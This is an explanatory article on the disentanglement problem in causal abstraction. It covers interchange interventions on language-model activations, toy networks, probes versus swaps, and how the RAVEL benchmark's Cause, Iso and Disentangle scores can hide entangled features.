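# The disentanglement problem in causal abstraction: why a feature found by intervention may encode several attributes at once

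## Features, interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network computes by examining its inner workings. Much of their work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, which predict how a text continues. They often try to find where in such a model a particular piece of information sits, such as which part of its internal state makes it answer "Europe" to the prompt "Paris is in the continent of". The usual test is to change that part and see how the answer changes. The disentanglement problem arises because a part can pass this test while also carrying other facts about Paris, such as its country and language.

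Researchers can record every number inside a language model as it runs and overwrite any of them exactly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast this with weather, brains and economies, where nobody has that kind of access. The hard part is turning these billions of numbers into a description that a person can follow and that is still true of the network.

### Activations and features

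A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and activation vectors of 4,096 numbers.

In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives and passes on the sum. This running total at each token is the residual stream. Two kinds of component write to it: attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and MLPs, small feed-forward networks that work on one token at a time. Both can affect later layers only through the stream, and Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) chose to look there in *RAVEL* because of this bottleneck.

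We can expect one such vector to encode many facts because Llama2-7B processes text from left to right, so the vector at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "Paris is in the continent of", the word "continent" comes after "Paris", so the vector at "Paris" would be the same if the rest of the sentence were about the time zone instead. Any information that later tokens draw from this vector must therefore be in it before the model processes the word for the attribute.

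A neural network usually spreads a single concept over many *neurons*, the individual numbers it computes, and its neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each one helps represent several concepts. Researchers such as Paul Smolensky made this point in the 1980s.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a toy network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

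h₁ = 0.94·x₁ − 0.34·x₂
h₂ = 0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂

The network adds h₁ and h₂, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is above zero. This output is correct for all four possible inputs. But neither neuron represents a single input, because both neurons change when either input changes. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the pair (h₁, h₂) is the pair (x₁, x₂) rotated by 20°. Rotating it back gives x₁ as the first coordinate and x₂ as the second.

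That reverse rotation is an example of a *featurizer*, a map from an activation vector to new coordinates. A *feature* is one or more of these coordinates, which a researcher proposes as the encoding of some attribute. When the featurizer is a rotation, a feature of k coordinates is a linear subspace, a flat k-dimensional slice of the space of activation vectors. An intervention must convert the new coordinates back into an activation vector, and a rotation allows this exactly because it loses no information. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many, are also featurizers, but they recover the original vector only approximately.

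Researchers have not settled whether rotations are enough for real language models. Under the *linear representation hypothesis*, they are. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues consider this hypothesis too restrictive to build into a theory and allow any invertible map, including non-linear ones.

### One interchange, step by step

An *interchange intervention*, which many papers call activation patching, alters how a model processes one input, the *base*, by inserting a value from another input, the *source*. In Huang and colleagues' example, the base is "Paris is in the continent of", the source is "Tokyo is a large city", and the feature being tested is a candidate for "continent".

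1. Run the model on the source. At one chosen layer, save the activation vector at the last token of "Tokyo".
2. Apply the featurizer to this vector and read off the value of the feature.
3. Run the model on the base. At the same layer, at the last token of "Paris", overwrite the feature with Tokyo's value, keep Paris's values for all other coordinates, and map the result back to an ordinary activation vector.
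4. Let the remaining layers run, and read the answer.

If the model now answers "Asia", that is evidence that the feature encodes the continent. The source sentence doesn't ask about continents, so the swap cannot have carried over an answer already computed in the source run. The swapped-in value also comes from a real input. Most arbitrary values would put the model in a state that no text produces, where its behaviour would be a poor guide to how it normally works.

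For a linear subspace the whole swap fits in one line. Let W be a matrix with k rows, each of them a direction in activation space, of length one and at right angles to the others (*orthonormal* rows). Then

h_new = h_base + WᵀW (h_source − h_base)

The bracket is the difference between the two activation vectors. Multiplying by WᵀW keeps only the part of that difference inside the subspace, which the formula then adds to the base. Because the rows are orthonormal, WWᵀ is the identity matrix, so W·h_new equals W·h_source and the feature has exactly the source's value. h_new equals h_base along every direction orthogonal to the rows. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the same operation as applying a full rotation to both vectors, swapping the chosen subspace, and rotating back.

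So the formula guarantees that everything outside the subspace stays as it was. It gives no guarantee about how many attributes lie inside.

### From single swaps to a claim about the computation

A change from "Europe" to "Asia" is one observation. To use many such observations to support a claim about what the network computes, a researcher has to say in advance what should happen under each swap. Causal abstraction is the theory of how to do this.

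The prediction comes from a *high-level causal model*, which consists of a few named variables, each with a set of possible values and a rule that computes it from the others. For the city prompts, the model could have a variable for the city, one for each attribute, and an output that gives the attribute requested in the prompt. The network is also a causal model, but it has an enormous number of variables, and nobody can grasp all its rules.

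An *alignment* pairs each high-level variable with a feature of the network and translates the feature's numerical values into the variable's values. Researchers can construct this translation by running both models on the same inputs, so that whatever value the feature takes on "Tokyo" is translated as "Asia". Geiger and colleagues point out that the abstraction fails for an alignment if two inputs give the feature the same value but give the high-level variable different values.

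The requirement is that matching interventions have matching effects. Start with the network, set the feature to its Tokyo value, let the run finish and translate the result into high-level terms. Or start with the small model and set its continent variable to "Asia". The two routes have to end in the same place. If L is the network, H the high-level model, τ the translation of states and ω the translation of interventions, then for every intervention i that the alignment covers:

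τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this relation to give an account of what it is for any system to implement a computation. They also warn that looser rules about which translations count may allow too many claims about what a system represents.

The toy network illustrates this requirement. Its natural high-level model has a variable V₁ that copies the first input, a variable V₂ that copies the second, and an output that is true when both variables are true. Suppose a researcher aligns V₁ with the neuron h₁. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the high-level model, the swap makes V₁ true. V₂ is already true, so the output becomes "true". In the network, h₁ takes the source's value of 0.60 while h₂ keeps the base's value of 0.94. Their sum minus 1.8 is −0.26, so the network outputs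 "false". The network therefore fails this test, although its output is correct on every ordinary input.

We can now align V₁ with the first *rotated* coordinate, for which W is the single row (0.94, 0.34). The base vector is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source vector is (0.60, 1.28). Their difference, (0.94, 0.34), lies entirely along W, so the swap transfers all of it. The sum minus 1.8 is now +0.08, and the network correctly outputs "true". The network had the same structure in the first test, which failed because of the choice of coordinates.

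### Interchange intervention accuracy

Exact agreement is rare in networks that solve complicated tasks, so researchers use a graded measure. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of interchanges on which the network and the high-level model give the same output. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

In the toy network, the rotated coordinate scores 16 out of 16 over all pairs of base and source. The neuron h₁, which is the wrong carrier, scores 15 out of 16, or about 94%, because it fails only on the pair worked through above. A wrong alignment can therefore have a high average score, and that score depends heavily on which pairs are included.

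The measure can still separate hypotheses that ordinary accuracy cannot. In the paper that contains the toy network, Geiger and colleagues also trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects are either both equal or both unequal. They compared high-level models that all solve this task perfectly but differ in their intermediate steps. One model computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. For this model, they reached an accuracy of 100% using distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation and its subspace by gradient descent. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%. Another model's only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object. No alignment for it exceeded 55%, where guessing gives 50%. These tests suggest that the network computes the equalities and does not represent the first object's identity in a form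 that the rest of its computation relies on.

Accuracy can also show where a large model performs a step of a computation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Their high-level model has variables for the starting month, the offset and the result. If a feature carries the starting month, moving it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". Such swaps succeeded more than 95% of the time at the last token of the prompt, just before the MLP of layer 18. Accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points just after the MLP. The natural interpretation, which the paper shares, is that the model combines month and offset at this point.

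### Why swap a value when one could predict it?

An older way to look for an attribute, which also takes less compute, is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from activations. Probes are often accurate. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on layer 7 of Llama2-7B, and for cities not seen in training, the probes predicted the correct continent 96% of the time and the correct country 78% of the time.

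The same probes also scored 100% for every attribute, including latitude and longitude, on new sentences about cities they had already seen. On unseen cities, they scored only 18% for latitude and 13% for longitude. They had probably learned to recognise each city and return its label. A vector of 4,096 numbers gives a linear classifier enough room to do that for a few hundred cities, even for a property the model never uses. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether any later layer uses it. A swap tests this directly, because the answer changes only if something downstream depends on what the researcher changed.

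In the work on months, probes show that Llama-3.1-8B represents months and weekdays in a circle, but interventions suggest that it does not seem to add months by moving round that circle. Probes recover the circle at the token that names the month or day. At the last token, however, where swaps show month and offset combining in layer 18, the probes found no reliable circle until layers 22 to 25. When Feucht and colleagues moved the result from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, the sum of six and eight (August is the eighth month). Across such month prompts, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting some where it came out 100 too high, and it never answered with a month.

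Swapping also has a weakness. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) observes that interchange intervention accuracy depends only on the high-level model's output, not on its variables or mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues encountered a consequence of this in their second experiment with learned rotations. They studied BERT, an older language model, after it had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found a feature that represented, with 100% accuracy, whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". They then searched for structure inside the feature and found that it split almost perfectly, with accuracies of up to 98%, into the identities of the two words. The feature had tested as a single relation, but it encoded the two words separately, and the model could work out the relation from them.

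## What it means for a feature to entangle several attributes

A swap that turns "Europe" into "Asia" can't show what else the feature affects, because the prompt tests only the continent. Huang and colleagues therefore repeat the swap with the same feature and Tokyo source, but change the base prompt to "People in Paris speak". If the model still answers "French", the swap has changed the continent without changing the language, whereas an answer of "Japanese" means the feature also encodes the language.

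### A definition by effect

A feature for attribute A *entangles* attribute B if interchanging the feature changes the model's answers to questions about B. This definition depends only on the model's behaviour, so researchers can test for entanglement by interchanging the feature and checking whether those answers change.

Entanglement comes in degrees, since a swap may change the language for some pairs of cities and not for others. It can also be asymmetric. Swapping the continent feature may change the language too, while swapping a language feature in the same model changes the answer for Paris from "French" to "Japanese" but leaves its continent as "Europe". Two cities that share a language can't reveal whether the continent feature also encodes language. Moving that feature from Buenos Aires into Madrid should change "Europe" to "South America", but people in both cities speak Spanish,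 so the language answer would stay the same even if the feature fully encoded the language.

Sometimes the swap changes the answer about B to something that is true of neither city. For example, the model may complete "People in Paris speak" with "Swahili". The definition counts this as entanglement because the answer about language changed, but it is weaker evidence that the feature encodes language, because the swap may have damaged the vector.

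### A causal model with separate attributes

To count "Japanese" as a side effect, we need a high-level causal model in which the continent can change while the language stays put. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, give one for the city task. Its inputs are the city E and the attribute Q that the prompt asks for. The rest is a short list of rules:

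continent = Continent(E)
country = Country(E)
language = Language(E)
answer = whichever of these Q names

If we set the continent to "Asia" while E is Paris, we override the first rule and leave the others in force, so the model should answer "Asia" to the continent question, "France" to the country question and "French" to the language question. These answers deliberately fit no real city, because the intervention tests whether we can change one variable in the network without changing the others.

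For a base city E and a source city E′, a clean feature for A therefore has to meet two conditions:

1. On prompts about A, the swap changes the answer from E's value to E′'s value.
2. On prompts about every other attribute, the answer keeps E's value.

Huang and colleagues score these conditions separately, as Cause and Iso. *Bucketing the Good Apples* applies both scores to Llama-3.1-8B, with language as the target and continent, country, latitude, longitude and time zone as the attributes that should stay the same. Either condition is easy to meet alone, because swapping the entire activation vector usually changes the target along with everything else about the city, and swapping nothing leaves every other attribute intact.

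The rules above also assume that each attribute is computed directly from the city, not from another attribute. But a network might compute the continent from the country. The right high-level model would then have the rule "continent = the continent of the country", and setting the country to "Japan" should change the continent to "Asia". A claim of entanglement therefore always depends on the choice of high-level model, because the same change in the answers is a side effect under the first model and a correct prediction under the second.

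This also explains how an entangled feature can pass a strict test of causal abstraction. If the high-level model's only variable is the continent and every prompt is about continents, a feature that also carries the language can score 100%. The problem appears when the high-level model has to cover language questions too. The feature's values for Tokyo and Beijing both translate to "Asia", but on a language prompt one yields "Japanese" and the other "Chinese", so setting the continent to Asia no longer has a single effect.

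Xia and Bareinboim (2025) study this kind of ambiguity in general in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*. Most definitions of causal abstraction rely on the *abstract invariance condition*, which forbids two low-level values from sharing one high-level value if their downstream effects differ. Total cholesterol violates this condition because HDL cholesterol lowers the rate of heart disease and LDL cholesterol raises it, so the effect of raising the total depends on which of the two went up. Xia and Bareinboim instead treat the high-level intervention as a probability distribution over the low-level ones. For the cities, that would replace the prediction "French" with a statement of how often the language changes and to what. Such a statement can be true, but it is much less useful than a feature that encodes only one attribute.

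### Predictability, right angles and shared neurons

Someone who knows only that a city is in South America can guess that its people speak Spanish and often be right. So a probe can predict the language better than chance even from a feature that holds only the continent. If the model computes its language answers from other parts of the vector, swapping the feature leaves those answers unchanged, so the feature doesn't entangle language with continent.

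Changing a feature can also change an attribute that the feature doesn't predict. Suppose an activation vector holds two numbers, u and v, each 0 or 1, and the model answers "yes" to question B when they differ and "no" when they match. If u is 0 on half of the "yes" inputs and half of the "no" inputs, no probe can predict the answer from u alone better than chance, but flipping u always flips the answer. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that most of the features they examined in two language models predicted only one concept, but steering one of them, by setting it to a high value, often changed several.

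People also treat right angles between features as a sign that the features are separate. Consider a network that stores two facts, A and B, each 0 or 1, as their sum and difference:

s = A + B
d = A − B

If a network stores s = A + B and d = A − B in different coordinates of a vector, the two features are exactly orthogonal. The network computes (s + d)/2 for prompts about A and (s − d)/2 for prompts about B. A base input with A = B = 0 has s = d = 0, and a source input with A = B = 1 has s = 2 and d = 0. Replacing only the base's s with the source's changes the output from 0 to (2 + 0)/2 = 1 for A and from 0 to (2 − 0)/2 = 1 for B. A researcher who had proposed s as the feature for A would see the expected change in A, but would miss the change in B unless they also tested prompts about B.

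A small overlap, however, can be harmless. In the toy network of the previous section, the neuron h₁ points 20° away from the direction that encodes x₁, and its cosine with the direction that encodes x₂ is −0.34. If later layers recovered x₁ and x₂ by rotating back and rounding to 0 or 1, swapping h₁ would give x₁ the source's value and leave x₂ unchanged for all 16 pairs of inputs. The error in x₂ never exceeds 0.44, so rounding removes it.

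In real models, low overlap between features is at best limited evidence that two attributes are separate. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) measured this overlap in diffusion language models, which generate text by revising many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Where two attributes had no learned features in common, the largest cosine between their features was 0.145. The paper still does not rule out interference, because later layers can mix the attributes and some attributes, such as positive sentiment and formality, tend to occur together.

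Orthogonality can still help when training builds it into the model. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) fine-tuned a language model around a fixed sparse autoencoder, with a penalty that pushed the features towards right angles. Performance on the target dataset stayed the same, and swapping two concepts worked much better than before. This result doesn't make orthogonality a reliable sign of clean features in a model trained without such a penalty.

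Entanglement also differs from polysemanticity. A feature that encodes only one attribute can still draw on polysemantic neurons, as the first rotated coordinate in the toy network does. A neuron that represents a single concept can also entangle several attributes. Suppose a neuron is active for Tokyo and no other city. If later layers use it to retrieve every fact about Tokyo, swapping its value changes the continent, the language and the time zone together.

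### Where entanglement comes from

When a swap changes both the continent and the language, the cause may lie in the method, in the model or in the world.

A feature may entangle attributes because the method selected too large a subspace. If the model represents the continent along one direction and the language along another, intervening on a plane that contains both directions will change both attributes, even though a single direction would have been enough to change one alone. *MIB* gives an example in which Gemma-2-2B answers multiple-choice questions. The high-level model first finds the position of the correct option and then fetches its letter. Mueller and colleagues tried to transfer the letter by swapping whole activation vectors, but this failed almost everywhere except at the very end of the network, because the vectors also contained information about position. Subspaces learned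 by DAS transferred the letter at nearly every layer, which shows that the model did represent the letter separately from the position and that the whole-vector feature had combined them.

The model may also store the attributes jointly. At some layer it might hold only a code for the city, which later layers use to look up whichever fact the prompt requires. No part of this code separately represents the continent, so a swap can change the continent only by changing the city, which changes the other attributes too. A better method can't isolate the continent at that layer, though the model may separate the attributes in later layers.

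Attributes can also be linked in the world. A city's country determines its continent, and its time zone often indicates its country. When such a link has few exceptions, training puts little pressure on a model to represent the attributes separately, and researchers have few pairs of cities that differ in one attribute but not the other. The wording of the answers can also link attributes, as in Huang and colleagues' dataset, where many time zones have names that begin with the continent, such as "Asia/Shanghai". When Huang and colleagues swapped a continent feature that DAS had found in Llama2-7B, the time zone answer changed 62% of the time. Some of those changes may be the correct effect of changing the continent.

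Researchers can also link attributes by accident when they choose their test pairs. In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues looked for the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition. In 17 + 25 = 42, the ones digits add up to more than 9, so the carry is 1, and setting it to 0 should make the model answer 32. They first used sources that differed from the base only in the carry, and swaps in Llama-3.1-8B seemed to locate the carry at the last token, in the middle layers. In those pairs, however, the tens digit of the answer changes whenever the carry does. With random sources, the swaps failed completely, and Mueller and colleagues concluded that the feature probably held the tens digit. Random sources can separate the two. For example, if the source for 17 + 25 is 30 + 47 = 77, swapping a feature for the carry would produce 32, while swapping one for the tens digit would produce 72.

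These causes are hard to tell apart after a failure. If a new method finds a clean feature where an old one didn't, the old method caused the failure. If every method fails, the model may store the attributes jointly, or the methods may share a limitation, such as searching only for linear subspaces at a single token. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may have no clean feature, and treat persistent entanglement as information about how the model organises its knowledge.

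### Disentangled representations in machine learning

The word has an older use in machine learning, where researchers tried to train networks whose internal representations keep the underlying factors of the data apart. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) proposed a formal definition in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*. Their example is a grid on which an object can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour. A representation of this world is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, one for each kind of change, so that a change of colour affects only the colour subspace. Each subspace may have several dimensions, and its axes may point in any direction within it. In an entangled representation, more than one kind of change affects the same subspace.

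This definition depends on how one divides up the changes, much as entanglement in a language model depends on the high-level causal model. The division can't always be chosen freely. Rotations in three dimensions, for example, don't split into independent rotations about three axes, because turning an object by 90° about one axis and then about another gives a different result if the order is reversed. Higgins and colleagues' definition therefore requires a representation to keep these rotations together in one subspace, and no training method can separate them.

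Suppose that the factors do separate. Could an algorithm find them just by looking at unlabelled data? Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that it can't without further assumptions. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be the true factors, with d > 1, and let them be statistically independent. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f such that

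- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
- every component of f(z) depends on every component of z (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere).

The simplest case is a pair of independent standard normal variables, z₁ and z₂. The variables (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and standard normal, but each mixes both originals, as s and d did above. Two processes, one with factors z and the other with factors f(z), can therefore generate identical data. An algorithm given only the data cannot determine which process produced it, and a representation that is disentangled for one is entangled for the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the result holds even with an infinite amount of data.

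The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that the right method could exploit. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged this and tested how well existing methods worked in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets, with 50 random seeds for each setting. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors.

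For language models, the theorem is a reason for caution about methods that learn features without labels, such as sparse autoencoders, though these also assume that only a few features are active at a time. It is no obstacle to a researcher who already knows that Paris is in Europe and Tokyo is in Asia, and who can use this knowledge to guide the search.

The older work also has a different aim. Mueller and colleagues point out in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that it tries to learn a representation from scratch, while interpretability researchers want a simplified causal account of a network that is already trained. An engineer who gets an entangled representation can change the training and try again, but a researcher describing a finished model can't. If the model stores country and language together, an accurate description has to include that fact.

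The tests also run in opposite directions. Under the older definition, one changes the world and observes which part of the representation changes, whereas in an interchange intervention one changes part of the representation and observes which answers change. A network could pass the first test and fail the second. Its continent subspace might respond only to continents, but a later layer might use that subspace to compute the language, so swapping the continent would still change "French" to something else.

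### What an entangled feature costs

The most direct consequence of entanglement is a wrong prediction. Someone who believes that a feature encodes only the continent will expect "French" after the swap but may get "Japanese".

Entanglement can also make edits go wrong. Huang and colleagues' dataset includes occupations, whose attributes include gender bias, duties, industry and place of work. They test for gender bias with prompts such as "The nurse left early because", which the model may continue with "she" or "he". A developer might try to remove the association between nurses and women by overwriting the feature that encodes it. If that feature also encodes the job's duties, the edit may remove the association but also cause the model to give wrong answers about what nurses do. The developer would not find these errors by checking only the pronouns.

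## Measuring effect and isolation: the RAVEL benchmark and its scores

If a feature encodes only an entity's continent, intervening on it should change the model's answer about the continent and leave its answers about other attributes unchanged. Testing both requires many entities with several known attributes each, and prompts that target one attribute at a time. Huang and colleagues assembled these in RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models).

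### Entities, attributes and prompts

RAVEL covers five types of entity and 23 attributes. Every entity has a value for each attribute of its type.

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
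| Verb | 986 | 60 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
| Physical object | 563 | 60 | biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

A city's country is closely tied to its continent and time zone, while its latitude and longitude correlate much less. But latitude and longitude are both numbers, so a method can't tell them apart by the form of the answer.

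RAVEL has two kinds of prompts. An *attribute prompt* mentions an entity and leads the model to give one of the entity's attributes. Some are plain sentences, some begin with a worked example ("city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in"), and some imitate a data file that breaks off just before the value. An *entity prompt* is Wikipedia text that mentions the entity without asking for any attribute. Attribute prompts can serve as either base or source, but entity prompts serve only as sources because they have no attribute answer to check.

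Before testing, Huang and colleagues removed facts that the model didn't reliably recall. If Llama2-7B placed Vancouver in the United States, swapping Vancouver's country into a prompt about Tokyo could produce "United States" even with a perfect country feature, and the test would count that as a failure. They kept the entities and templates on which the model was most accurate. For cities, this left 800 entities and 90 templates, with an average accuracy of 97.1%. Average accuracy for the other four entity types was between 94.3% and 96.4%. The researchers counted a latitude within two degrees as correct and judged by hand whether a verb's definition was sensible. The results therefore describe facts that the model recalls reliably, and probably apply better to well-known cities than to obscure ones.

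The benchmark has two test settings. The *Entity* setting uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing, with the same prompt templates throughout. The *Context* setting splits the templates in the same way and keeps the entities the same.

A method can do well on familiar objects but badly on new ones. Multi-task DAS (MDAS), a version of DAS that Huang and colleagues also trained to leave the other attributes unchanged, found a colour feature for physical objects. Swapping this feature gave the source's colour 61.5% of the time for familiar objects in new templates, but only 19.8% of the time for new objects. Much of what MDAS learned about colour seems specific to the objects in its training data.

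The Entity setting is harder for some attributes than for others. An unseen city lies on one of six continents, and the training data can include all six. Each of the 986 verbs has a unique definition and a unique past tense, so when a verb is unseen, the value to transfer is also new.

### One pair of cities, several correct answers

If Paris is the base and Tokyo is the source, the correct answer after a swap depends on which attribute the prompt asks for and which feature the researcher swapped.

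| Question about Paris | Correct answer after swapping the continent feature | Correct answer after swapping the language feature |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | Asia | Europe |
| Language | French | Japanese |
| Country | France | France |

RAVEL's data files store both possible labels with each pair of base and source. In an example that Huang and colleagues give with their code, the base is the prompt about Rome and Tokyo above, and the source is the text fragment "in what is now southern Vancouver". The label is "Canada" for a test of the country feature and "Japan" for a test of any other feature.

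### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

Let F_A be the feature proposed for attribute A. Write A(E) for the value of A for the base entity E, and A(E′) for its value for the source entity E′. The scores are then

Cause(A) = share of swaps of F_A, on prompts about A, after which the model answers A(E′)

Iso(A) = average, over every other attribute B, of the share of swaps of F_A, on prompts about B, after which the model answers B(E)

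Disentangle(A) = ½ · [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

Iso is the average of the shares computed for each of the other attributes, so each attribute has equal weight regardless of how many prompts it has. The score for an entity type is the average of Disentangle over its attributes, and the overall score is the average over the five types. City features alone require 36 measurements, because each of the six features is tested on six questions. The overall score combines 109 measurements across all five types into one number.

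Later work still averages the two scores. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, learns which of an autoencoder's features to transfer from Tokyo to Paris and then averages effect (Cause) and isolation (Iso). *C²R* (2026) uses the same average to check a new training constraint for sparse autoencoders. The score was comparable with and without the constraint, so the paper concludes that it preserves disentanglement. But the average would also stay the same if the constraint had lowered Cause by ten points and raised Iso by ten.

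### What trivial interventions score

If a proposed feature is empty, swapping it changes nothing. Iso is then close to 1, falling short only because of the model's ordinary mistakes, and Cause is close to 0, so the Disentangle score is about 50%.

At the other extreme, the researcher can swap the entire activation vector whatever the target is. This scored 40.5% on unseen entities.

A short calculation covers both cases. Suppose an intervention is the same for every target attribute, and base and source differ on all of them. Averaging over the questions, let p be the share of answers that take the source's value, q the share that keep the base's value, and r the share that match neither. These add up to 1. Averaged over the attributes, Cause equals p and Iso equals q, so

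Disentangle = ½ · (p + q) = ½ · (1 − r)

An intervention of this kind can't average more than 50%, whatever its strength, and it falls below that only when some answers fit neither entity. The whole-vector swap's score of 40.5% implies that r, the share of such answers, was about 19%, or somewhat more if some pairs shared a value. The empty feature therefore scores higher than the whole-vector swap because it produces fewer of these answers, even though neither intervention separates any attributes.

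The limit applies to the average over attributes, so a single attribute can exceed it. If a whole-vector swap changes the country 90% of the time and the other attributes 70% of the time, the score for country is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 60% without any disentanglement. It therefore helps to report the trivial baselines for each attribute alongside the method's results.

### The result on verbs

On unseen verbs, MDAS had a Disentangle score of 49.5%, and plain DAS had 51.8%. From these figures one might conclude that the two methods found features of similar, middling quality. The separate scores, in percent, look quite different. (Huang and colleagues list Iso before Cause, the reverse of the order here.)

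| Attribute | DAS Cause | DAS Iso | MDAS Cause | MDAS Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 12.0 | 90.3 | 6.5 | 97.6 |
| Past tense | 92.0 | 11.9 | 1.2 | 88.4 |
| Pronunciation | 19.5 | 89.4 | 25.0 | 89.5 |
| Third-person singular | 85.8 | 13.6 | 2.5 | 85.4 |
| Average | 52.3 | 51.3 | 8.8 | 90.2 |

MDAS's features had almost no effect. Swapping its past-tense feature produced the source verb's past tense about once in 80 attempts. MDAS's high Iso score is therefore no evidence that it had isolated the past tense, because an empty feature would have scored at least as well.

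The DAS averages are also misleading, because two of the four features change very little and the other two change nearly everything. None of them works about half the time and causes side effects about half the time, as a reader might infer from the average Cause of 52.3 and Iso of 51.3. The definition and past-tense features have almost the same Disentangle score (51.2% and 52.0%), even though one changes very little and the other changes nearly everything.

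How Huang and colleagues chose their settings may have contributed to this. They tried several feature sizes, from 32 to 2,048 dimensions for DAS and MDAS, and kept the one with the highest Disentangle score on the data reserved for that choice. Larger features generally have a higher Cause score and a lower Iso score. When no size separates the attributes well, a large feature that changes everything and a small one that changes nothing both have a Disentangle score of around 50%, so a difference of a point or two can decide which one the researcher reports.

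Reading the Cause and Iso scores together solves this problem. MDAS also had an Iso of about 90 on cities, but its Cause was 57.1, so part of the vector did carry the target attribute. Plotting Cause against Iso for several feature sizes is even more informative, because two methods may differ only in how much of one score they trade for the other.

### One bad attribute among several good ones

Reporting Cause and Iso separately still leaves an average inside Iso. Suppose that swapping a continent feature changes the continent 84% of the time. The answers about country, language, latitude and longitude each stay put 90% of the time, but the answer about the time zone stays put only 10% of the time. Then

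Iso = (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/5 = 0.74

Disentangle = (0.84 + 0.74)/2 = 0.79

A score of 79% is higher than the 73.4% that MDAS averaged on unseen cities, the best result in Huang and colleagues' comparison. Yet editing the continent with this feature would nearly always change the time zone too. This almost complete entanglement lowers the score by only eight points, from 87% to 79%.

Averaging over features further reduces the effect of such failures on the score. If latitude and longitude were completely entangled with each other but otherwise perfect, each of their features would lose ten points, but the average over all six city features would fall by only 3.3 points. *HyperDAS* (2025), a method in which a second network chooses where to intervene, outperformed MDAS on RAVEL's cities in Llama3-8B, and some of its runs reached a Disentangle score of about 94%. It also learned highly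 similar subspaces for latitude and longitude. This similarity doesn't prove that the two attributes change together, but they could do so even with an average score of 94%.

A simple remedy is to report the score for the worst attribute along with the average. For the continent feature above, that means reporting the 0.1 for time zone. Whether such a score is acceptable depends on the use. Someone correcting the continent a model gives for a city may not care about the city's time zone, but someone claiming that the model has a separate variable for continent has to explain the low score.

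### The attribute-by-attribute matrix

The results fit in a square matrix with a column for each feature and a row for each question. Each cell gives the share of swaps of the column's feature after which the answer to the row's question took the source's value. The diagonal holds the Cause scores. Clean features would have values near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere. In the matrix that Huang and colleagues drew for cities, one cell records that DAS's continent feature changed 62% of the time zone answers.

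Unlike an average, the matrix also shows whether entanglement is asymmetric, since each direction has its own cell. Huang and colleagues used the matrices to find the attribute pairs that remained entangled under every supervised method they tried.

Each off-diagonal cell gives the share of answers that took the source's value, which can be smaller than the share that changed (1 − Iso). Suppose we swap the continent feature from Tokyo into Paris 100 times, with different prompts about language. The model answers "French" 70 times, "Japanese" 10 times and "Swahili" 20 times. The Iso share for language is 0.70, because 30 answers changed, but the matrix cell is 0.10, because only 10 answers took the source's value. A matrix like this one can therefore have low off-diagonal values even when the swaps are damaging the vector. Reporting the shares of all three outcomes distinguishes a feature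 that carries Tokyo's language from one that only disrupts the answer about language.

### How well does doing nothing do?

The 50% baseline holds only when the base and source have different values for the target attribute. If both cities are in Asia, "Asia" is the correct answer before and after the swap, so an empty feature succeeds.

Huang and colleagues seem to have avoided most such pairs when measuring Cause. For physical objects, size has four possible values, from millimetres to kilometres, so at least a quarter of randomly drawn pairs would share a size. An empty feature would then have a Cause of 25% or more. But differential binary masking (DBM), which learns which existing coordinates of a vector to swap, had a Cause of only 2.0 for size, with an Iso of 98.0.

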